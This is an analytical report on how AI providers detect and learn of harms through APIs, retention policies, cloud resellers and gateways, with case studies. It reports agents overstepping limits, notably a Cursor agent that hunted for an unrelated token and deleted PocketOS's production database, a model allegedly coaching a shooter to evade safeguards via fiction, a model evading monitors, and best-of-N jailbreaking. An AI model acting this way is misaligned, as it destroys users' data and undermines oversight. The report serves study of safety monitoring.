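A provider can link requests to a person more easily than to a task, provided that the integrator cooperates. OpenAI asks integrators to send a safety identifier, which replaced an older field called "user", according to OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*. The integrator hashes a customer's username or email address, turning it into a code that doesn't reveal the original, and sends that code with every request it makes for that customer. OpenAI can then tell which requests came from the same person without learning who it is. For visitors who haven't logged in, the integrator can send a code for the current visit instead.

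OpenAI recommends these identifiers for products in which individuals interact with a model, but doesn't require them. They don't carry over from one of its APIs to another, so an app that handles both text and speech has to send the identifier separately for each. The same person's identifier may also differ between companies. If one shop hashes a customer's email address and another hashes her username, OpenAI will count her as two people.

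OpenAI uses the identifiers mainly to act against misuse. It introduced the present system with GPT-5 to stop people from obtaining hazardous information, and sorts requests by risk. If it suspects a user, it may hold back an answer that would normally appear word by word while it runs further checks, and show the answer only if it passes. When OpenAI is highly confident that someone has broken its rules, it blocks that identifier, and every later GPT-5 request that carries it returns an error. OpenAI currently can't unblock an individual identifier, so a mistake could be hard to correct. The block also depends on the integrator stopping the person from opening a new account and getting a new identifier.

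If an integrator sends no user identifiers, OpenAI can act only against the integrator as a whole. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach high risk levels first gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it loses access to GPT-5. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a similar policy for models with advanced hacking skills. OpenAI may suspend just the user concerned, after warnings and human review, if the integrator sends identifiers. Otherwise it may suspend the whole integrator, so one user's requests could cut off everyone else on the same app.

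OpenAI also loses information without identifiers, because it can't tell whether forty suspicious requests came from one person or forty. Complaints are harder to follow up too. If the woman reports her injury and the shop has been sending identifiers, it can recompute hers and ask OpenAI to search for it, as long as the records still exist. Otherwise, the shop needs another way to identify the exchange. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* advises integrators to keep the ID of every API call for this kind of purpose.

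Anthropic has a comparable optional field for a hashed user ID, and gateways can pass such IDs on to several providers, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*. In October 2026 Anthropic added user profiles, which let an integrator register a customer and identify that customer on each request. Anthropic can then restrict one customer instead of the whole integrator, and the integrator can check whether it has done so. A profile can include a country, a hashed email address and the customer's account status, but Anthropic's *Create User Profile* marks all of these as optional, and Anthropic does not verify them, according to its *User Profiles*. The registered customer may also be another company, in which case the profile does not distinguish between the people who use that company's product.

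Companies have more incentive to send user identifiers when misuse of their product is likely. A company that runs a chemistry tutor for thousands of anonymous students has good reason to worry that one of them will get the whole service blocked. A shop that sells descaler has much less reason to worry, and may never add the code to send identifiers. Accidents can happen in either product, so the provider may have the least information about users in products where accidents are the main danger.

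Even a full set of identifiers would not have linked the electricity supplier's ten requests to one another. Each identifier would probably have stood for the supplier or one of its employees, and would have appeared on thousands of requests about other customers.

### Harm in the text and harm in the outcome

A provider can recognise some harms from the text alone. Instructions for making a nerve agent, for example, are dangerous no matter who requests them or through which company's product. A provider can run the same filters on API traffic as on its own chat app and block a harmful answer before sending it. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes filters that monitor both inputs and outputs for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filters sometimes block legitimate requests by mistake.

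The API is in one respect the better place to look for harms like these. Anthropic's study covered agents from thousands of customers, including ones that handled laboratory chemicals and responded to fires. A provider that studied only its own coding agent would learn little about such uses. The provider can also compare integrators with one another, which the integrators can't do themselves. If the forty shops' bots all gave the bad advice about bleach, then after a single complaint the provider could search whatever API text it had kept for the other cases.

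Even when a request looks plainly harmful, its text may not be enough to show whether it is. For example, the apparent data thefts in Anthropic's sample could include security teams testing their own defences, who may send much the same requests as thieves. In a first-party product, the account's history and the rest of the session might help the provider tell them apart. In an API request, the only context may be the integrator's description of its own purpose, which a thief can falsify.

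Other harms are visible only in outcomes, because they depend on facts outside the text. A correct drug dose can injure someone if the software attaches it to the wrong patient's file. A provider can't see such facts directly in its own chat app either, but it may learn them from the user's account, later conversations or complaints. With an integrator's product, it may have none of these. The difference between what a provider can see in its own app and through its API is therefore fairly small for harmful content but much larger for harmful outcomes.

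The bleach answer falls in between, because a chemist who read it would see at once that it was dangerous, but filters for misuse wouldn't flag it. A provider could build a filter for dangerous household advice, and it would work equally well on the shop's bot and the chat app. The filter still wouldn't show whether she had used the bleach.

Agents also make some outcomes visible through the API, because the software will often include a tool's errors or a user's angry reply in the next request. Failures inside a computer system are the easiest to see this way because they tend to produce a message. In the electricity supplier's case, the tool worked as intended. If the man's wife ends up in hospital, he will probably ring the supplier that day, but the provider's last record may be a confirmation that the meters are off.

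## How retention terms, cloud resale and other companies' software narrow the view

When the shop reports the woman's injury, the provider can look up the exchange only if it still has the text. Under an ordinary API contract, the provider usually keeps the text for about a month. But under some customers' terms it keeps nothing, and when a customer buys the model from a cloud company, the text may never reach the provider.

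### What OpenAI keeps from its API

OpenAI logs nearly all use of its API to detect abuse. The logs may include prompts, responses and the results of its classifiers, and OpenAI normally keeps them for up to 30 days. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or it needs them to protect its services or other people. If a solicitor's letter arrives six weeks after the poisoning, OpenAI will therefore usually have deleted the logs.

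Some features also need to store data to work, and OpenAI calls this data application state. If the shop's software uses OpenAI's stored conversations, for example, they stay on OpenAI's servers until someone deletes them. The bleach answer could therefore remain there much longer, but only if the shop's supplier built the bot to use this feature.

OpenAI customers with sensitive data can apply for modified abuse monitoring or zero data retention. After giving written notice, OpenAI can withdraw these terms from a particular customer for particular models and apply private retention or safety retention instead.

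| Arrangement | Text that OpenAI keeps to detect abuse | Who at OpenAI may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Default | All prompts and outputs, for up to 30 days | The terms don't rule out human review |
| Modified abuse monitoring | None | Nobody |
| Zero data retention | None | Nobody |
| Private retention | Prompts and outputs, in encrypted logs on OpenAI's servers | Automated systems only, unless the law requires human review |
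| Safety retention | Whatever classifiers flag as a possible breach of the rules | Human reviewers |

Modified abuse monitoring and zero data retention differ in how they treat application state. Modified abuse monitoring lets customers use every feature, including those that store data, while under zero data retention OpenAI ignores any instruction to store a response. Some features don't qualify for zero data retention and may store data anyway, so an integrator whose contract includes zero data retention can still leave conversations on OpenAI's servers.

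All these arrangements have an exception for suspected child sexual abuse material. OpenAI scans the images and files that customers send and, if a classifier detects possible abuse material, keeps the image for a person to review. The law requires OpenAI to report apparent cases.

Safety retention is for investigating or preventing severe risks. It lets OpenAI start reading flagged text from a customer it suspects, but it can't recover what OpenAI has already discarded, so it is more useful against a continuing fraud than for reconstructing an accident.

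Even with zero retention, OpenAI's software examines each request as it arrives. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes monitoring all outside use of its GPT-6 Astra model that involves tools, looking for signs that the model is acting against its instructions. This monitoring covers agents that other companies have built. Such a monitor might catch an agent deleting files it was told to leave alone, but OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers pushed it to.

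### Why Anthropic required 30 days of logs

Checking requests one at a time can miss misuse spread across several conversations. An OpenAI manager gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone might ask about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one ask about remote access or what security tools can detect. An ordinary system administrator could ask any of these questions, but together they might be preparation for a break-in.

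Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives another example, "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. If a filter stops 99.5% of such attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who sends 300 of them has a 1 − 0.995^300 chance of at least one success, or about 78%. A provider could identify the attacker by counting the 299 or so failures. It would need to keep the filter's alerts but none of the text. But counting alerts doesn't help when, as in the break-in example, no single request is suspicious enough to cause one.

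On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models at the time, even for business customers who had zero retention. By default, none of its staff can read the retained text. A small group of approved reviewers can read what automated systems flag, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless the text has been flagged or the law requires the company to keep it. In a risk report that Axios quoted in August, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

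Customers had serious reasons to object. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many work under rules about who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety. If another company holds such data, these customers may have to notify all their own customers and rewrite contracts. End users have reasons to worry too. The woman with the descaler never agreed to anything with the model's provider, and thieves could steal the extra copy of her conversation on its servers, or a court could demand it. The documents Cox obtained about people reading prompts make this worry easier to understand, although those prompts came from ChatGPT rather than the API.

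The evidence for keeping logs comes mostly from organised attacks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites an operation, documented by Anthropic in September, that targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Anthropic also says that thieves sometimes use credentials stolen from a business customer, and that this is hard to detect without comparing new traffic with the customer's normal behaviour. In those cases the customer is a victim too, so it has its own reasons to want the monitoring.

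### Two ways to monitor text that the provider doesn't hold

OpenAI did not follow Anthropic's rule. On 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes roughly as follows:

1. The customer's prompts and outputs go into storage that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that uses its own storage, encrypted with keys that only the customer has.
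2. OpenAI's automated systems analyse related interactions together.
3. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity, without any of the text, and decides whether to act against the account.
4. The customer receives the full alert and investigates it. It can choose to send OpenAI the relevant text, for instance to appeal against a suspension.

Anthropic then announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, designed with more than 100 customers. It also lets a customer keep the text in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, while Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic. The software looks for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. It sends its flags directly to the customer. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention Anthropic receiving a copy, whereas OpenAI's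 system explicitly sends OpenAI a short alert.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both relied on signals derived from the text but originally disagreed about how much of the text the provider also needed. Anthropic wanted enough to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI was content to keep the alert and leave the investigation to the customer. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic moved most of the way to OpenAI's position, at least for customers that qualify.

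OpenAI had promised a technical white paper and the start of a rollout in September. Its API documentation now lists zero retention with Private Safety Processing among its data controls and refers customers to a set-up guide and an appendix of the white paper. Anthropic's system entered public beta in November. Pogorelec reports that it produces "Safety Cases" that contain no prompts or responses and that a customer's security team can feed into its existing alarm systems.

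The terms for the newest models still differ. OpenAI offers approved customers zero retention, except on models for which it has withdrawn that option from them. Anthropic's standard policy for Claude Fable 5.2 is 30-day retention. Until the new safeguards reach them, eligible customers can use the model with zero retention, but only for their own internal business applications. A bank's research assistant for its analysts could qualify. The shop's bot apparently could not, because it talks to the public, so for now this exemption limits Anthropic's view of companies' internal use more than its view of integrators' products.

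### Which links in the chain the new systems restore

The retention terms affect the five steps from harm to record in different ways:

| Step | 30-day logs at the provider | Ordinary zero retention | Private Safety Processing or Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trace exists | With the provider | Only in the integrator's own records | In storage that the customer controls |
| Someone notices it | Provider's software compares requests, and its staff can read flagged ones | Provider's software checks each request separately | Provider's software compares requests, and the customer's staff investigate |
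| Someone ties it to harm | Usually the integrator or the injured person | The same | The same |
| Someone ties it to the model | Provider can check its logs | Integrator has to check its own records | Customer can check the stored text |
| Someone reports it | Provider can support a report with the text | Provider depends on the integrator's account | Provider needs the customer to share the text |

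The new systems help most with the second step, mainly in cases of deliberate misuse. If a customer's employee spreads the preparation for a break-in over two weeks, Private Safety Processing could connect the requests even though no one at OpenAI could read them. It could also detect an agent that continues after its user has told it to stop, which is one of OpenAI's examples.

The system would help less in the woman's case, because it looks for attackers and disobedient agents, and the bleach answer involved neither. The electricity supplier's ten requests are also hard to catch, even though the system could now analyse them together, because the agent did what its owner asked and nobody was misusing it. A provider could add a check for missed warnings about vulnerable customers, but neither company has announced anything like it.

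The new storage would help after a complaint. Under ordinary zero retention, a shop that kept no chats would have nothing to examine. With Private Safety Processing, it has the woman's question and the model's answer in its own cloud account. Its staff could confirm what the bot told her and send the text to the provider, but they might send nothing if they expected a lawsuit. The investigation now falls to a retailer that may never have investigated an AI incident, which fits Gogia's point that zero retention moves the investigative work rather than removing it.

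If each shop holds its own text under its own keys, the provider can't search across customers. With ordinary logs, its staff could respond to one complaint about bleach by searching the other thirty-nine shops' traffic for the same answer, within the month. Without those logs, staff would have to run a new automated check in every customer's storage, which neither OpenAI's preview nor Anthropic's announcement mentions. For accidents, the ability to search across customers is a stronger argument for provider-held logs than the hacking cases that both companies emphasise.

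Human review also helps sort real problems from false alarms, as Anthropic acknowledges. With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI may have to decide whether to suspend a hospital's account knowing only that an alert was severe and concerned a topic such as biology. The hospital can clear itself by sharing the text, but its privacy rules may forbid that.

### Models bought through a cloud company

Many integrators get their models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, whose clouds already hold the integrators' data. What the model's developer can see then depends on which service the integrator chose. Anthropic's *API and data retention* divides these services by which company is the "data processor", the legal term for a company that handles data on a customer's behalf. Anthropic is the data processor for Claude Platform on AWS, the version on Google Cloud that Anthropic manages, and Claude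 in Microsoft Foundry (the model service on Microsoft's Azure cloud). The cloud company is the data processor for Amazon Bedrock and the version that Google manages. An integrator that buys Claude from Amazon may therefore have its conversations handled by either Anthropic or Amazon, depending on the service.

Bedrock's rules changed twice in 2026. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that with every earlier Claude model, customers' prompts and outputs stayed inside AWS, Amazon's cloud business. When Fable 5 launched in June, AWS explained that customers could use it on Bedrock only if they agreed to send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which required 30-day retention and human review. The security research firm Securosis objected that this removed Bedrock's main attraction and made it a version of Anthropic's own service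 with fewer features.

Anthropic's current policy still requires retention on Bedrock for customers without an exemption, but the retained text now stays in AWS. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores all Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS stores only the traffic that its classifiers flag, also for up to 30 days, and eligible customers can ask it to store none. In the bleach case, AWS would keep the exchange for up to 30 days if the shop's bot ran on Fable 5.1, even though nothing had flagged it, but AWS's abuse logs would probably not contain it if the bot ran on one of those OpenAI models.

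Bedrock customers can also set their account to zero retention, which means AWS doesn't durably store requests and responses or share them with the model's developer. The setting doesn't override a developer's retention rule, because AWS blocks requests from these accounts to models that require retention. Customers can still avoid the rule by choosing a different model.

Pogorelec reports that when customers adopt Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on Bedrock or on the Google-managed service, the cloud company runs the safeguards and all the data stays within its cloud. Support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come. Under this arrangement, hundreds of integrators may use an Anthropic model without Anthropic handling any of their conversations, and Anthropic will learn of a problem only if the customer or the cloud company reports it.

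Anthropic sets stricter terms for especially risky work. Its *Cyber Verification Program*, which loosens some restrictions for approved security professionals, normally requires data retention and human review of automated flags. Customers on Google's Agent Platform have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use. Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of these flags, so the programme is open there only to organisations with an exemption from the retention rule. A developer can therefore get some visibility through a cloud company by making it a condition of access. Anthropic does this where it fears misuse, so an ordinary business, such as a shop that sells descaler, has no need to join the programme.

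The extra company also makes complaints slower and easier to lose. If the shop bought its bot from a software firm that uses Claude through Bedrock, the woman's complaint might have to pass from the shop to the firm, then to AWS and then to Anthropic. The 30 days may be over by the time it arrives.

### Gateways and other makers' harnesses

A gateway can keep end users distinguishable to the provider by passing on an integrator's safety identifiers. If the gateway uses its own API key and sends no such identifiers, customers of many unrelated products could look like one very busy account.

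Gateways can also switch models mid-conversation, for instance when one provider's service is down. The next model receives the earlier messages, possibly with no indication that another company's model wrote some of them. If the woman asks two questions and a different model answers each, the gateway's routing records may be the only reliable evidence of which model recommended the bleach. Safety identifiers don't help, because they identify only the person.

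A provider also sees less when people use its model through another company's software. A programmer might pay for a Claude subscription, meant for Anthropic's own apps, and use it to run another company's coding agent. Anthropic still has the programmer's account and receives the text that passes through the model. But the other company's software controls when to ask for approval, what to show on the screen and which parts of the history to send, so Anthropic doesn't automatically learn if the programmer approves an action without reading the request or stops the agent halfway through deleting a folder.

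In 2026 Anthropic restricted the use of its subscriptions in such harnesses. One of its reasons was that they lacked the telemetry its own software sends, which is automatic reports about how the software is running. Without these reports, Anthropic has more difficulty finding out why a session went wrong, and a subscriber whose agent breaks may well complain to Anthropic even when the other company's software is at fault. Critics saw a commercial motive. Subscribers pay a fixed price, while API customers pay for what they use, so the restriction pushed heavy users towards Anthropic's own tools or the API, where they would pay more.

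The telemetry argument has some merit, since Anthropic's research on approvals and interruptions depended on data from Claude Code. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic objected to subscriptions in particular. The same harness running on an API key would also lack Claude Code's telemetry, and Anthropic sells API access to companies that make rival coding agents. One of them, Cognition, welcomed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards because "customer data and identities never leave our side". Anthropic accepts far less information from Cognition than it would get from a subscriber using an unapproved harness, which suggests that price played a large part in the objection.

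The restriction's effect on what Anthropic can see depends on where the users went. Anthropic can see more about those who switched to Claude Code, because it now has their accounts and their telemetry. It can see about as much as before about those who bought API access for the same harness. Those who subscribed through the harness's maker may now reach Claude through that company's API account, in which case Anthropic can no longer tell them apart unless the company sends identifiers.

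## How harms in each channel come to the provider's notice

A provider that holds no text, or can't tell one end user from another, depends on other people to find out that something has gone wrong. Even in their own chat apps, providers seldom see what happens to users afterwards. News of a harm can reach a provider by at least seven routes:

| Route | First-party products | Third-party integrations |
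|---|---|---|
| Provider's own detection | Can combine filters with accounts, history and linked sessions | Can filter requests, but often can't link them |
| User complaints | Go to the provider, which can look up the account | Go to the integrator, which may or may not pass them on |
| Integrators' reports | Don't exist | Probably the most direct route for an ordinary accident |
| Security researchers and consumer groups | Can test the app and know whose it is | Can test the product, but may not know which model it uses |
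| Journalists | Can name the provider from the product | Often know only the product's name |
| Lawsuits | Normally name the provider | May name only the integrator |
| Police and regulators | Can ask the provider about a named person | Usually need the integrator's records first |

The provider's filters and researchers' tests can both detect problems before anyone is hurt. Lawsuits and police enquiries normally start after an injury or a loss. Regulators sometimes ask questions before they know of a particular case. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and six other companies to report how their chatbots may affect children and teenagers, according to *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report on hazardous toys for the US consumer group PIRG (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025).

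It is hard to know how much each route contributes. The closest figure comes from a cloud-service analysis by Yan and colleagues (2025), cited by Sidhu and colleagues, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of production incidents. These incidents were service failures, not injuries. Many customers notice an outage within minutes and know whom to call, whereas the woman with the descaler may never connect the gas with what a bot told her. The figure also leaves out anything that neither people nor monitors detected.

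### Three cases in first-party products

On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, at a home and the local high school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier. According to a letter from OpenAI's vice-president for global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026), an automated system had detected the account and passed it to human reviewers to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. The reviewers banned the account but did not contact the police, because they found no "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

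The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack (CGTN, 2026). OpenAI discovered the shooter's second ChatGPT account only after police released the shooter's name, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return had missed the second account.

OpenAI needed the shooter's name from an outside source to find records it already held. This works in a first-party product because the provider has accounts to search. If the shooter had used another company's app built on OpenAI's API, OpenAI might have had only a hashed code or nothing, and the police would have had to start with the app's maker.

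The decision in June 2025 not to alert the police was harder than it looks in hindsight, because many people type violent things and harm nobody, and a company that reported all of them would send police to the homes of many innocent people. An OpenAI spokesperson made roughly this argument after the attack. But OpenAI no longer defends the threshold it used. O'Leary wrote that its newer criteria allow for users who never mention a target, a weapon or a date, and that it would refer the same account to the police today. She also promised a direct contact point for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of the thresholds that trigger a flag. DW quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologising for not having alerted the police.

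Much about the conversations remains uncertain. In September 2026 the magazine Mother Jones alleged that ChatGPT had vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom, and had advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting requests as fiction. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) points out that the article doesn't describe its sources. If the allegation is true, the model's answers may have contributed to the attack, which is a problem beyond OpenAI's failure to warn the police. A court may settle the matter. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California over that failure, and lawsuits can force companies to hand over records that they would not have published.

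The public also learned through a lawsuit that Adam Raine, a 16-year-old American, had died by suicide in April 2025 after consulting ChatGPT. His family sued OpenAI for wrongful death in late August, about four months later. Murray and colleagues write that ChatGPT had given him guidance on suicide, and treat the case as an example of safeguards that weaken over a long conversation. OpenAI acknowledged that August that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew.

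The conversations took place in OpenAI's own app, so the company could have detected the danger while he was alive. The death itself was harder to detect, because an account whose owner has died looks the same as one whose owner has lost interest. His family knew about the death and could connect it with the chats, and they knew which company to sue because ChatGPT is OpenAI's own product.

Anthropic used Clio to find a spam network in its chat app without outside help. Providers are well placed to detect this kind of misuse themselves, because the people responsible repeat the same behavior and don't want to complain. Anyone who saw the resulting spam would have had trouble guessing that Claude was involved.

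### Three cases through the API

OpenAI learned of a larger spam operation on its API from a security company. SentinelLABS's *AkiraBot*, an analysis that the research team of the security company SentinelOne published in April 2025, describes a program that posted advertisements in the contact forms and chat boxes of small businesses' websites. It worked in a few steps:

1. The program copied text from the website it was targeting.
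2. It sent that text to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini model, along with a template and an instruction to act as a helpful assistant that writes marketing messages.
3. The model returned an advertisement that mentioned the business by name and described what it did.
4. The program got past the website's defences against bots and posted the message.

Every message was different, so spam filters that look for repeated text were of little use. The operation had targeted more than 420,000 websites since September 2024 and posted on at least 80,000 of them.

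OpenAI could see the first three steps or their results, but the fourth happened on the spammer's side. Any one request would have looked like the work of a small marketing agency. Many requests together offered better clues, because the same instruction and template kept arriving under two API keys with details of different, unrelated businesses. A legitimate mailing firm might send similar traffic, though, so a provider that spotted the pattern would still have had to investigate.

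SentinelLABS researchers found archives of the program's code and logs, which contained the model's name, two API keys and lists of the websites. OpenAI investigated and disabled "the API key involved" about seven months after the date of the earliest files. Its statement mentioned only one key, but OpenAI also promised to disable anything connected with the operation.

Some recipients had complained before then in one-star Trustpilot reviews of the advertised companies, but OpenAI had no particular reason to look there. With the shop's bot, an honest business stands between the provider and the injured person and can pass complaints on. AkiraBot had no such integrator, because the API customer was the spammer.

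The talking teddy bear Kumma had an integrator, the Singapore-based toymaker FoloToy. Murray and colleagues bought it along with three other AI toys and questioned it as a child might, and then at greater length. Running on its default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Kumma told the testers where to find knives, pills and matches. In conversations of up to an hour, it also discussed sexual practices in detail and sometimes raised new ones itself. The testers were adults looking for failures, so they found a hazard rather than an injury.

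OpenAI had a reasonable chance of noticing this earlier. Both the questions and the answers passed through its API, and FoloToy's instructions to the model probably mentioned that it was playing a toy bear. OpenAI's policies forbid integrators from exposing minors to sexual content, and it told PIRG that it monitors its services for breaches. But it cut off FoloToy's access only after PIRG released the report on 13 November 2025. OpenAI confirmed the cutoff the next day, according to Futurism. It is not known whether Kumma had held such conversations with actual children, or for how long.

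One of the findings that news reports repeated most was that Kumma gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match. Customers could change the bear's model on a web page, and it gave these instructions while set to Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral. PIRG's report makes this clear, but OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) mentioned advice on finding and igniting matches in explaining why OpenAI suspended the toymaker, and left out Mistral. A later Futurism article also described instructions for lighting a fire and named only OpenAI as the supplier of the bear's model. Anyone who compiled an incident database from the news coverage would probably attribute the match instructions to GPT-4o.

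FoloToy first promised to withdraw only its Kumma bear, then withdrew all its products, but resumed sales before the end of the month. Futurism found that the models customers could now choose for Kumma included two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. AFP, citing FoloToy's website, reported that the bear ran on Coze, a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. These reports could both be true if Coze was the default, but a parent with a complaint would struggle to work out which company's model the toy had used.

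Providers also ask little about what a new customer plans to build. Futurism reports that in March 2026 PIRG tried signing up for API access with OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI and found almost no vetting. The text of the requests, or a critic, may therefore be a provider's first sign that its model is inside a toy.

The third case involved Cursor, a coding tool. On 24 April 2026 a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gives this account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it found mismatched login details. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, and searched for a token, a kind of password for software, that would let it. It found one in an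 unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but its hosting company, Railway, let every such token delete anything. The agent sent a single command, Railway's system required no confirmation, and nine seconds later the data and the backups on the same volume were gone.

Crane noticed at once and alerted Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes. The next morning, rental firms had no record of who the customers at their counters were. On Sunday evening, Railway recovered data from its disaster backups, according to The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds*, and it changed its system so that such deletions no longer take effect immediately. Neither Anthropic nor Cursor had commented publicly by then.

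Anthropic may have had excellent evidence of what happened. If its arrangement with Cursor let it keep the text, its records would include the agent's search for a token, the deletion command, and a later exchange in which Crane asked the agent to explain itself and it listed the safety rules it had broken. That list is poor evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it afterwards in reply to an angry customer. But such admissions would be easy to search for in a provider's agent traffic, and the provider could use them to find many accidents that nobody had reported.

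Crane aimed his complaints at Cursor and Railway and put off the question of the model's responsibility. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* also notes that he gave more weight to the surrounding systems. This division of blame is fair, since a token with narrower permissions or a backup kept elsewhere would have limited the damage whatever the model did. But it put the least pressure to respond on Anthropic, which could have checked whether the same model was deleting other customers' data.

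Similar accidents happen in Anthropic's own tool. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Anthropic can start searching for others after one complaint about Claude Code, but it would probably have needed Cursor's help to find the requests behind the PocketOS deletion.

Here are the six cases together, not counting the Claude Code deletion:

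| Case | Product | Who noticed first | What the provider could have seen | How long it took | What the provider did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge | ChatGPT | OpenAI's automated system | Flagged conversations on one account; it missed a second account | Ban came about eight months before the attack; police heard after it | Banned the account, later contacted police and changed its criteria |
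| Adam Raine | ChatGPT | His family | His conversations, but not his death | Lawsuit came about four months after his death | Acknowledged that safeguards can weaken in long chats |
| Spam network | Claude's chat app | Anthropic, using Clio | Many accounts making matching requests | Unknown | Removed the accounts |
| AkiraBot | Spammer's own program on GPT-4o mini | SentinelLABS | One template arriving repeatedly under two API keys | About seven months from the earliest files | Disabled an API key |
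| Kumma | FoloToy's bear, on GPT-4o by default | PIRG's testers | Sexual content in the toy's requests and answers | One day from publication; time before that unknown | Suspended FoloToy |
| PocketOS | Cursor on Claude Opus 4.6 | The customer, Crane | Perhaps the deletion command and the agent's apology | Public the next day | Made no public statement in the first days |

The six selected cases illustrate how providers learn of harms, but they don't measure how common each route is. They can't show that outsiders find most harms in integrators' products, because a problem that an integrator reported privately and the provider fixed would rarely make the news.

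The three API cases were also unusual because outsiders could find out which model was involved. Crane had picked the model himself and paid extra for it, FoloToy let its customers choose, and AkiraBot's code contained the model's name. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, could therefore name both Claude Opus 4.6 and Cursor three days after the deletion. The AI Incident Database also lists the deletion. For other toys, PIRG's testers couldn't establish which model the robot Miko 3 used, and they found the names of the AI companies behind Curio's toy rocket only in the small print about children's data. If the rocket or the robot had failed as badly as Kumma, PIRG might not have been able to name the model provider with confidence.

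### Why an integrator may stay silent

No public account of the Kumma or PocketOS case mentions a report from the integrator to the model's provider. FoloToy or Cursor may have sent one privately, but integrators often have good reasons not to report.

The most obvious risk to the shop is to its reputation. It sells descaler under its own name, and if the bleach story becomes public, customers will blame the shop rather than a model they have never heard of. FoloToy withdrew its whole range after one bad report on one toy. A company that finds such a problem first can correct it quietly and keep selling.

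The provider can also punish the integrator. OpenAI cut FoloToy off in response to the Kumma report, which was sensible given what the bear had told its testers. But other integrators will have noticed that the company they are supposed to inform can switch off their product. A shop whose whole customer service runs on one model would take a risk by volunteering that its bot had put someone in hospital. A provider could make integrators less afraid to report by treating an honest, prompt report more leniently than a failure it learns about from the press.

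Liability usually also discourages integrators from reporting harm to the provider. If a shop writes to the provider that its bot told a customer to mix bleach and acid, the customer's solicitor may later obtain the letter. The shop's lawyer might prefer to settle with the customer confidentially, in which case neither of them tells the provider. But a shop that faces a large claim may want the provider to pay part of it, and then it has to explain what the model did. Whether the shop reports the harm will depend on the size of the claim and on how its contract with the provider divides responsibility.

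The integrator often doesn't know that the model was at fault. In the PocketOS case, the model's decision, Cursor's safeguards, Railway's tokens and the location of the backups all contributed. Crane lists earlier complaints about Cursor, several from Cursor's user forum, in which agents deleted files or ran commands after users had told them not to. In one case from December 2025, a Cursor team member blamed a critical bug in the feature that is supposed to restrict the agent. If that was right, the fault lay in Cursor's software and there was nothing to report to a model provider. But the provider could check whether the same model also ignores such instructions in other harnesses, and it has no reason to do so if it never hears about the case.

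An integrator can also solve its own problem without finding the cause. The shop can add a line to the bot's instructions forbidding advice about bleach, which protects its customers from that mistake within the hour. Working out what went wrong, finding the request and writing to the provider would take someone a day or more, and would mainly benefit other shops, some of them competitors.

Integrators do have reason to report faults that cost them money and that they can't fix themselves. A software company whose agent keeps deleting its customers' files will want the provider to improve the model, and may press hard for it. The reports providers receive therefore probably overrepresent losses to the integrator and underrepresent harm to its customers. The shop would most likely be quicker to report a bot that gave descaler away than one that gave bad advice about using it.

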